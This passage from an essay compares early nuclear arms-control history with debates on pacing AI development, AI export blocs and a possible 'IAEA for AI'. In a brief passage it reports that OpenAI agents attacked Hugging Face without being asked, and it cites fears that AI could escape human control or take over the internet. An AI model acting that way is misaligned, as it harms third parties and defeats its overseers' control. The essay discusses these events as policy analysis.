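Truman gave his order before anyone had a workable design. The design that the committee had doubted in 1949 turned out to be poor, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one in early 1951. In their version, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, then proposed a full test for November 1952, while Teller wanted it four to six months earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) takes these dates from a 1952 memorandum by the physicist Hans Bethe. Bethe also denied that the Soviets could have got a usable hydrogen bomb just by developing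 what the spy Klaus Fuchs had told them in 1946.

In April 1952 Acheson appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, and two former State Department officials, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson. Its secretary was McGeorge Bundy, who taught government at Harvard. That September, the panel advised the government to postpone the test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would explode a thermonuclear device.

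Nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so the proposed ban on tests would stop the weapon without restricting research. Other countries could detect an explosion of several megatons (millions of tons of TNT) from its debris, so no inspector would have to enter the Soviet Union, and the two sides could avoid much of what had divided them over the Baruch Plan. If the Soviets refused or cheated, the United States could hold its own test soon afterwards, having lost some months but kept its designs and its stock of atomic bombs. The panel also worried that the American test was due three days before a presidential election and that its debris might help Soviet scientists work out the design.

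American experience supported the claim about detection. The US Air Force analysed debris from two Soviet atomic tests in 1951 and found no sign of the high-energy neutrons that a thermonuclear weapon would produce, according to *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. But the parties would have had to agree on what they were banning. Two weeks after its first thermonuclear test, the United States exploded a 500-kiloton bomb (equal to 500,000 tons of TNT) that worked by fission alone. It was more powerful than the first Soviet thermonuclear device, so a limit on the size of explosions would not have separated the two kinds of bomb. Both countries were also interested in "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to improve fission.

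Truman's senior advisers rejected the postponement on 9 October. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defence, wanted the idea dropped at once and any papers about it destroyed. The test, code-named Mike, took place on 1 November at Enewetak in the Marshall Islands and wiped out the island of Elugelab (National Security Archive, *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, 2015). The yield was about twice what its planners had expected.

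| Date | Country | Yield | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | Two-stage; about 80 tons, far too heavy to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400 kilotons | Single-stage, with layers of fusion fuel around a fission core |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |

### Whether the United States missed a chance

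Thirty years later, Bundy argued in the *New York Review of Books* that Truman and his advisers had considered building the bomb or renouncing it, but had never properly examined a mutual ban on testing, which would not have required them to trust Stalin. He thought the best time for a ban was before the Mike test, because afterwards it would have required the Soviets to stop when only the Americans knew how to make the weapon.

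Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, disagreed. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and nothing would have made them give it up. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and either way would have pressed on and exploited it. Sakharov had met Beria and worked inside the programme, so his judgement of the leadership deserves a lot of weight.

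However, even if he is right about Stalin, Bundy could still be right about the ban. The panel expected the United States to detect a Soviet test and then test in turn, so the danger of Soviet cheating depends on how large a lead it could give them. Herbert York, the first director of the second American weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the 1949 committee had been basically correct. He reckoned that if the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 before making an all-out effort, it would still have had a multi-megaton bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or shortly after, and it would have had its atomic bombs in the meantime. This argument is persuasive on the military risk, but it barely addresses whether a president could have politically survived the news that the Soviets had tested first.

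Stalin also died in March 1953, and his successors arrested Beria that June. If a ban had been proposed in late 1952, other Soviet leaders would soon have had to decide on it, and Sakharov's judgement is weaker evidence about them.

Soviet records opened after 1991 support both sides of the dispute. German Goncharov, a physicist in the Soviet programme who later wrote its history, published some of the key dates in 1996. A government order of June 1948 had already put physicists to work on a hydrogen bomb, so American restraint in 1949 could not have kept the Soviets from starting. But the order to build one came on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. This is what the security dilemma predicts, although the timing alone does not prove that Stalin was responding to Truman. The records also can't show how Stalin would have answered an offer, because he never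 received one.

Soviet accounts also complicate the panel's assumption about detection. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, wrote with two colleagues in 1996 that Soviet fallout analysis was not yet good enough to learn anything useful from Mike. Sakharov remembered collecting fresh snow in the hope of finding traces of the explosion, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain. A ban would therefore have been easier for the Americans to check than for the Soviets in its first years. The Soviets could still have relied on newspapers to report an American test, since thousands of servicemen took part in such tests.

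### Calls to hold back AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Like the 1949 majority, they rejected a whole class of technology because of what it might do to humanity. The statement is very short and does not explain how to verify the ban or what a country should do if its rival carried on.

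Employees of the leading AI companies followed with a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. A copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 entries as of 28 July, some of them anonymous. Like the members of Oppenheimer's committee, the signatories know the technology from working on it, but they have no official role in advising a president.

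In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, known as recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

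Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, rather than stop training models. He also proposed that they let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to that step alone. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

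According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. He believes that a China in the lead would take the risks that American companies avoid, and could dominate democracies militarily if nothing went wrong. He would therefore keep restrictions on chip exports. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on safety.

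This condition makes his plan less dependent on China than the 1952 proposal, because American companies could slow down without waiting for an answer from Beijing. But it also limits the time for safety research to what their lead allows. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This is close to what the panel advised in 1952, and the merits of Lifland's plan likewise depend on how much harm a failed attempt would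 do.

Estimates differ on how much slowing down would hurt the American position. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, gives a similar lead of six to seven months but is more hopeful. It argues that Chinese companies learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies released models later, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. Limiting American companies' computing power would therefore use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. The argument is plausible as long as China depends on American work, but it weakens as Chinese researchers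 discover more methods themselves.

The United States had another safeguard in 1949, because it could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with atomic bombs. Nuclear weapons might protect it in the same way today if China got ahead in AI, but analysts disagree about this, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Some fear that advanced AI could find a rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Rendall and his co-authors also believe that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Sakharov's warning about Stalin is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to American restraint.

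Other critics questioned Amodei's reasoning or his motives. Bauschard asks what a lead in AI means when one country might have the best model and the other more robots and factories, and warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it was too late. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. This is a little unfair, since Amodei's argument covers both possibilities, but the case for a mutual halt is strongest when the danger is loss of control. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have nothing to gain from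 building superintelligence first, and it would be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly met this objection in November by outlining legislation that would require audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without arguing that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

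The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay, but the American and Chinese governments did not. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*) and, according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*, called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei's plan is to keep China short of chips now and negotiate later, when the United States is further ahead.

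### Whether an AI breakthrough would announce itself

A hydrogen bomb had to be tested, and other countries could detect the test. American officials disagreed about whether to acknowledge Mike publicly. *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952), a National Security Council memorandum written eleven days after the explosion, records that the State Department accepted a draft announcement, while the secretary of defence called any announcement unwise. But with or without an announcement, officials could not stop radioactive debris from drifting around the world.

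AI developers also have to test their models, but they do it on computers inside their own buildings. A company can measure a new model's abilities, and even use it to build the next one, without anyone outside noticing. There is also no agreed equivalent of a successful explosion. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, because no one knows at what level of ability AI becomes uncontrollable. Rendall and his co-authors write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often badly off. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

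Companies announce new AI models, and outsiders can test them, but a company may have been using a model itself long before releasing it. Large data centres are easy to see, but they only show who could train a powerful model.

Accidents are perhaps the best candidate. The participants in *ModelTalk* say the Hugging Face attack persuaded people whom years of talk about extinction had not. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who have advised the US government on AI, predict that an AI incident with a large death toll will eventually drive Trump to seek a deal with Xi. But Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence does not exist yet. An accident might therefore give both governments a reason to agree without giving either a way to verify the other's compliance.

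People can also disagree about what an accident shows. Alberto notes that the attacks of 2026 might reflect either uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence by companies, and a government that wants to keep going can choose the second explanation. Nobody could dispute that a ten-megaton explosion had taken place. But clear evidence does not guarantee restraint. The Soviet test of 1949 was unmistakable, and Truman responded by building the hydrogen bomb.

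Amodei's embedded evaluators would make up for the missing signal by observing inside a company what no foreign instrument could detect. This would require inspectors, which the 1952 panel had managed to avoid. American companies may accept evaluators in their offices, but a mutual limit would also require them, or something equally revealing, in Chinese companies.

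## Atoms for Peace, 1953 to 1957, and the spread of AI through allies and blocs

President Dwight Eisenhower spoke to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, four months after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, and proposed a much smaller plan than the Baruch Plan. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved" give some of their uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor, to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He thought the plan's great advantage was that countries could start without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection, an issue that had contributed to the failure of the 1946 talks.

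Eisenhower hoped the pool would begin to shrink the world's stockpiles, since material given to the agency could not go into bombs. But equal contributions would have taken a larger share of the Soviet stockpile, because the Soviet Union had roughly 120 nuclear weapons and the United States had nearly 1,200. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days after his speech that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. Grieco later described this kind of calculation as a reason for the weaker side to refuse. Moscow replied that the pool would take only a small part of each country's material and leave both free to make bombs with the rest, and asked for a promise not to use nuclear weapons.

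### How the pool became an inspectorate

The two governments negotiated privately through most of 1954. The Soviets wanted a ban on using the bomb before they would discuss an agency, while the Americans said they would set one up without the Soviets if necessary. The Soviets dropped this condition in the autumn. The United States and seven friendly countries that had uranium or nuclear expertise drafted a statute, and in early 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them in Washington to revise it.

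A conference of 81 states adopted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule began. Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* notes that the vote was unanimous. The statute came into force on 29 July 1957.

By then the pool had become a minor part of the plan. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but few countries asked for any. Uranium had turned out to be more plentiful than people had thought in 1946, and a 1954 American law let friendly countries get reactors and fuel directly from the United States. Neither superpower wanted to give away enough material to limit its own arsenal. By 1957 the American stockpile had grown to about 5,500 weapons and the Soviet stockpile to about 650.

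The agency was still useful because exporters wanted to know what their customers did with nuclear material. Eisenhower had avoided inspection of countries that owned bombs, and the IAEA ended up inspecting those without them. Under the statute, a country that received help through the agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose. Inspectors could examine its plant designs, check its records and visit at any time. If they found a violation, the agency could cut off its help and report the country to the Security Council. Countries could also ask the agency to monitor deals they had made with each other.

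Atoms for Peace offered technology in return for safeguards, and recipient countries objected to some of the terms. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, argued that only countries that needed help would face inspection, while the great powers built whatever they liked. He particularly disliked a clause that let the agency take charge of the plutonium that recipients produced. The Soviet delegation often supported him. Under the compromise, countries could keep the plutonium they needed for research and for reactors they already had or were building.

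The statute succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed largely because it required little of the superpowers. Neither had to disarm or open its weapons plants to inspection, and both preferred that other countries not get the bomb. The statute's success shows that enemies can act on a narrow shared interest during an arms race, but it is poor evidence that they will restrain themselves.

### Reactors, clients and the Indian test

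In May 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that Eisenhower's plan could spread the material for bombs. The Soviets had a diplomatic interest in finding fault with the plan, but they were right about the physics. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and a chemical plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel. The consultants of 1946 had said much the same when they proposed putting plutonium production under international ownership.

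Both superpowers exported reactors anyway, partly to win friends. In January 1955 the Soviet Union offered research reactors and fuel to China and four of its allies in Eastern Europe. In June Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors for friendly countries, and by the end of the decade the United States had signed agreements with dozens of them. A country that buys a reactor depends on its supplier for a long time, because the reactor needs fuel, parts and trained staff. The American designs that most countries bought for power stations ran on enriched uranium, which for years came almost entirely from the United States.

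This dependence had limits. Moscow helped China with reactors and plants for making bomb material, and in 1957 promised it a sample bomb. After the two governments quarrelled, Moscow withheld the bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China still tested its own bomb in 1964.

India shows what could happen when a supplier did not insist on inspection. In April 1956, while diplomats were still working on the IAEA's statute, Canada agreed to provide a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement provided for inspectors. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel itself, so India did not depend on foreign enriched fuel. The reactor started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India had a plant to separate the plutonium it produced.

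On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government said the test was a peaceful nuclear explosion and therefore did not break its promises. Canada disagreed and stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter terms for their sales.

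India also had two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, which the IAEA did inspect, and the plutonium for the test did not come from them. This suggests that safeguards helped, but only weakly, because India had no need to divert plutonium from Tarapur while it had an uninspected source elsewhere.

### The American package

The United States now promotes AI exports for similar reasons. Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Senior Commerce official William Kimmitt said the next generation of AI infrastructure should rest on American "technology, standards, and values", in a statement from the department's export agency, the International Trade Administration.

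The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed terms. Companies apply in groups, and each group must offer a "full stack" of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. Normally, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value must be American, and Americans must own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. Companies from "countries of concern", which include China, cannot be members. A group also cannot use a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country.

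The department received 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reported that this was three times what officials had expected, and that one official, David Fogel, called the programme "a race America has to win".

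On 16 November 2026 the department chose the first 33 groups for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer foreign governments a menu of the groups' packages, and that the groups get faster export reviews and help finding federal finance. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

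These figures count the companies that want to sell and do not yet measure demand from buyer countries. Under the programme's terms, selection does not guarantee an export licence or a customer. A second phase, open for applications from 30 November, may be a better indicator of demand, because companies can apply for help with a particular deal.

A country that took a reactor under safeguards accepted inspectors who checked that it was not making weapons, whereas the AI programme's conditions mostly concern who supplies the equipment and how to secure it. Buyers also face American export controls on chips, but these are mainly meant to keep computing power away from China and a few other countries. No inspectors check whether the owner of a Brazilian or Emirati data centre is training a dangerous model.

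### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a separate grouping called Pax Silica to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other things AI depends on. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including the European Union, which signed in June according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By then, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation.

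Signing the original declaration does not commit a country to much. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is more demanding. Its signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies is a joint task, and they plan five working groups on matters such as supply chains and security. Only ten countries signed it at first. Besides the United States and Britain, they were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

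The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the aim as drawing a "political and material perimeter". The San Francisco signatories speak of security that no country can achieve alone, but they mean security among partners. Palme's doctrine was about security between adversaries, so by his standard this arrangement is closer to an alliance than to common security.

Little has been built so far. The first site would be a 1,620-hectare industrial hub in the Philippines. In November the country had still not signed the framework agreement, though its Board of Investments expected to do so by the end of the year. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports complaints that the project will displace farmers and fishing communities.

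### China's models and its new organisation

China offers other countries AI on looser terms. It has promised to provide high-performance open-source models to the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Users who download an open-weight model can run and adapt it on their own computers without buying anything from the developer or telling it what they are doing. Uptake is hard to measure because many users sign no contract, but some users are well known. Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica, but AI Singapore, a national research programme there, built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

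China has also created an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 and warned developing countries about an AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* lists training, joint research and sharing open-source models among the organisation's offerings. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation will be based in Shanghai and promote cooperation and "global governance" of AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The ministry mentions no duty to open data centres to inspection or to stop buying from the United States.

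The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, among them Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That is a respectable membership for an organisation proposed a year earlier, but the benefits it has promised its members are still mostly plans.

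Xi added two proposals at the 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Daily Jagran (2026) describes them as an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, meant to give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. The cloud platform could matter more in the long run, because a government that rents computing power from China might lose access after a quarrel with Beijing, while it could keep using a model it had already downloaded.

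### Whether these are blocs

A bloc here means a group of states tied to one great power for its technology, rules or protection. AI is producing weaker blocs than nuclear energy did in the 1950s, and many countries deal with both sides. India signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, after hosting the summit where Xi made his BRICS proposals. Indonesia and Brazil joined the Chinese-led organisation but also buy American chips, for which they and Singapore now need licences, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Saudi Arabia buys Nvidia chips for its national AI company, while its state oil company has run a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its own data centre. Even Chinese companies had American permission to buy 272,000 older AI chips by May 2026, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for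 China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

A large part of the reason is that a company can often switch language models in weeks, whereas a country that bought an American power reactor depended on American fuel for years. Chips, data centres and cloud contracts are harder to replace, and they give the United States most of its leverage. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment before its 2024 deal with Microsoft because Washington was concerned about such equipment being used alongside American technology. American pressure could therefore divide the hardware market even if everyone keeps using Chinese models.

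Open-weight models, like the CIRUS reactor, protect the customer's independence by removing the supplier's control. India preferred natural uranium because it wanted a reactor whose fuel no foreign government could cut off, and a developing country today may prefer an open-weight model because no foreign company can switch it off.

### The United Nations

Countries that do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing can turn to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research for governments each year but cannot tell them what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Security Council held a briefing on AI in September 2026.

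The United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026, while China and Russia voted for them. That November, at a meeting in Shenzhen chaired by Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that SI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Since 2023, China has supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI also quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for a framework based on consensus and for measures to keep AI under human control. MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that make one look possible. None of the statements it quotes offers inspection of Chinese laboratories. Russia has joined China's organisation but has been less keen on the Security Council's role, and in 2023 its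 delegate questioned whether the council should discuss AI.

American opposition makes a strong UN agency unlikely for now. The Security Council could make binding decisions, but the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. In 1954 Washington could threaten to found an atomic agency without Moscow because the United States had most of the technology to offer. China could likewise found an organisation without the United States, but that organisation would have no access to the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

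### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea. The proposal would require any project above a certain level of ability or computing power to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that interest in a single agency faded within a year. It argues that the risks are too varied and relations between the great powers too difficult for one body, and predicts several overlapping institutions instead. This is a fair political prediction, but one of those institutions could still be an agency with a single narrow job, although it would be harder to decide what that agency should count.

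The IAEA's safeguards depend on a kind of bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors work out:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by measuring how much a plant holds, because removing some leaves less behind. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, the missing 8 kilograms are about what the IAEA assumes a country needs for a first bomb. The method has weaknesses even with plutonium. In a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a one percent measurement error comes to 80 kilograms, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

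Software is different, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The published weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An agency could keep a list of the most capable models and the people with access to them, and it could check how well companies guard the models. These measures would be useful, but they would assess security rather than account for every copy.

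Chips are a much better candidate, because they are physical objects and a factory can give each one a serial number.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does a theft leave a gap in the stock?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **How much makes a danger?** | About 8 kilograms | Thousands today, fewer as methods improve | One copy |
| **Can a supplier put pressure on a user?** | Yes, by withholding fuel | Yes, by withholding replacements and updates | Not after publication |

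An agency that counted chips would face the same difficulties as the draft treaty to halt AI, because it would still have to find out what the chips were doing and lower its limits as methods improved. Counting chips could prevent some dangerous models from being trained, but once somebody had published a model's weights, it could not limit the model's spread in the way that safeguards limit the spread of plutonium.

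The bargain would also be harder to repeat. Countries accepted the IAEA's inspectors because they got reactors and fuel in return. A country that can download a capable model for free has less reason to accept an inspector, so an agency would have to offer something that can't be downloaded, probably chips or access to large data centres. The United States already licenses chip exports and could add conditions on how the chips are used. If China sold enough chips on easier terms, buyers could avoid those conditions, so the two exporters would need a common rule, as nuclear exporters found after 1974.

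Even then, the AI agency would mostly inspect customers. The IAEA could do its main job, stopping new countries from getting the bomb, without inspecting the superpowers' weapons plants. An AI agency with the same exemption would not inspect the American and Chinese companies that train the most capable models, so it would miss most of the danger that led Altman and his colleagues to propose one.

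## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961, and the measured gap in AI

The IAEA's statute had been in force for just over two months when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Sputnik was an 84-kilogram metal ball that sent out a radio signal. The rocket that carried it, the R-7, mattered more because it was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which had made its first successful long-range flight that August. A country that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also send a nuclear warhead to the United States.

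Sputnik did not show that the Soviet Union had a missile force. Such a force would need warheads that survived the heat of re-entry, accurate guidance, factories, and launch sites with trained crews. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike, Scientists Plan Discussions On Missiles, Satellite Progress* (1957), even Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the air force who wanted immediate steps to catch up, accepted that the Soviets had no operational ICBM yet. He expected them to have one soon.

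### Eisenhower and the public

Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters on 9 October that the satellite and the missile were "related only indirectly". He said the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". TIME's *The Race to Come* reported that he did wish American engineers were further ahead on missiles.

At a private meeting on 8 October 1957, the deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that an American army rocket could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier. According to DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957), officials at the meeting worried less about a great Soviet scientific advance than about growing competition in high technology. NASA notes that the administration even saw an advantage in Sputnik, because it helped establish that satellites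 could pass freely over other countries.

Eisenhower also knew that American U-2 spy planes, which had been photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956, had not found a large missile force. He could not tell the public this without revealing the flights.

The public had much less reason to be calm. In November the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. In December the first American attempt exploded on its launch pad on television. Between these launches, Eisenhower received the Gaither report from a panel he had originally asked to study fallout shelters. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but the press soon learned of the report's conclusions.

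Eisenhower gave way on some things. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later paid for the network that grew into the internet. Congress then created NASA, a civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science and languages. A history published by Cornell University Press credits Eisenhower with scaling back the plans of people who wanted to do much more. These investments were sensible even if the Soviets were not ahead, but some of the other things the United States did because it feared a missile gap were not.

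### The missile gap in numbers

The missile gap was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ones entered service, and 500 a year or two after that. Later forecasts were lower but still alarming. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (8 May 1961) records what each agency had predicted the year before. The table compares those figures with an estimate of 21 September 1961, which the State Department has since published in part.

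| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |

The Soviet Union actually had four launchers at Plesetsk in the north and could also have fired from its test range at Tyuratam. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September analysts wrote that, at the low end of their estimate, the Soviets could fire only a token salvo from Tyuratam and one other complex, "perhaps Plesetsk".

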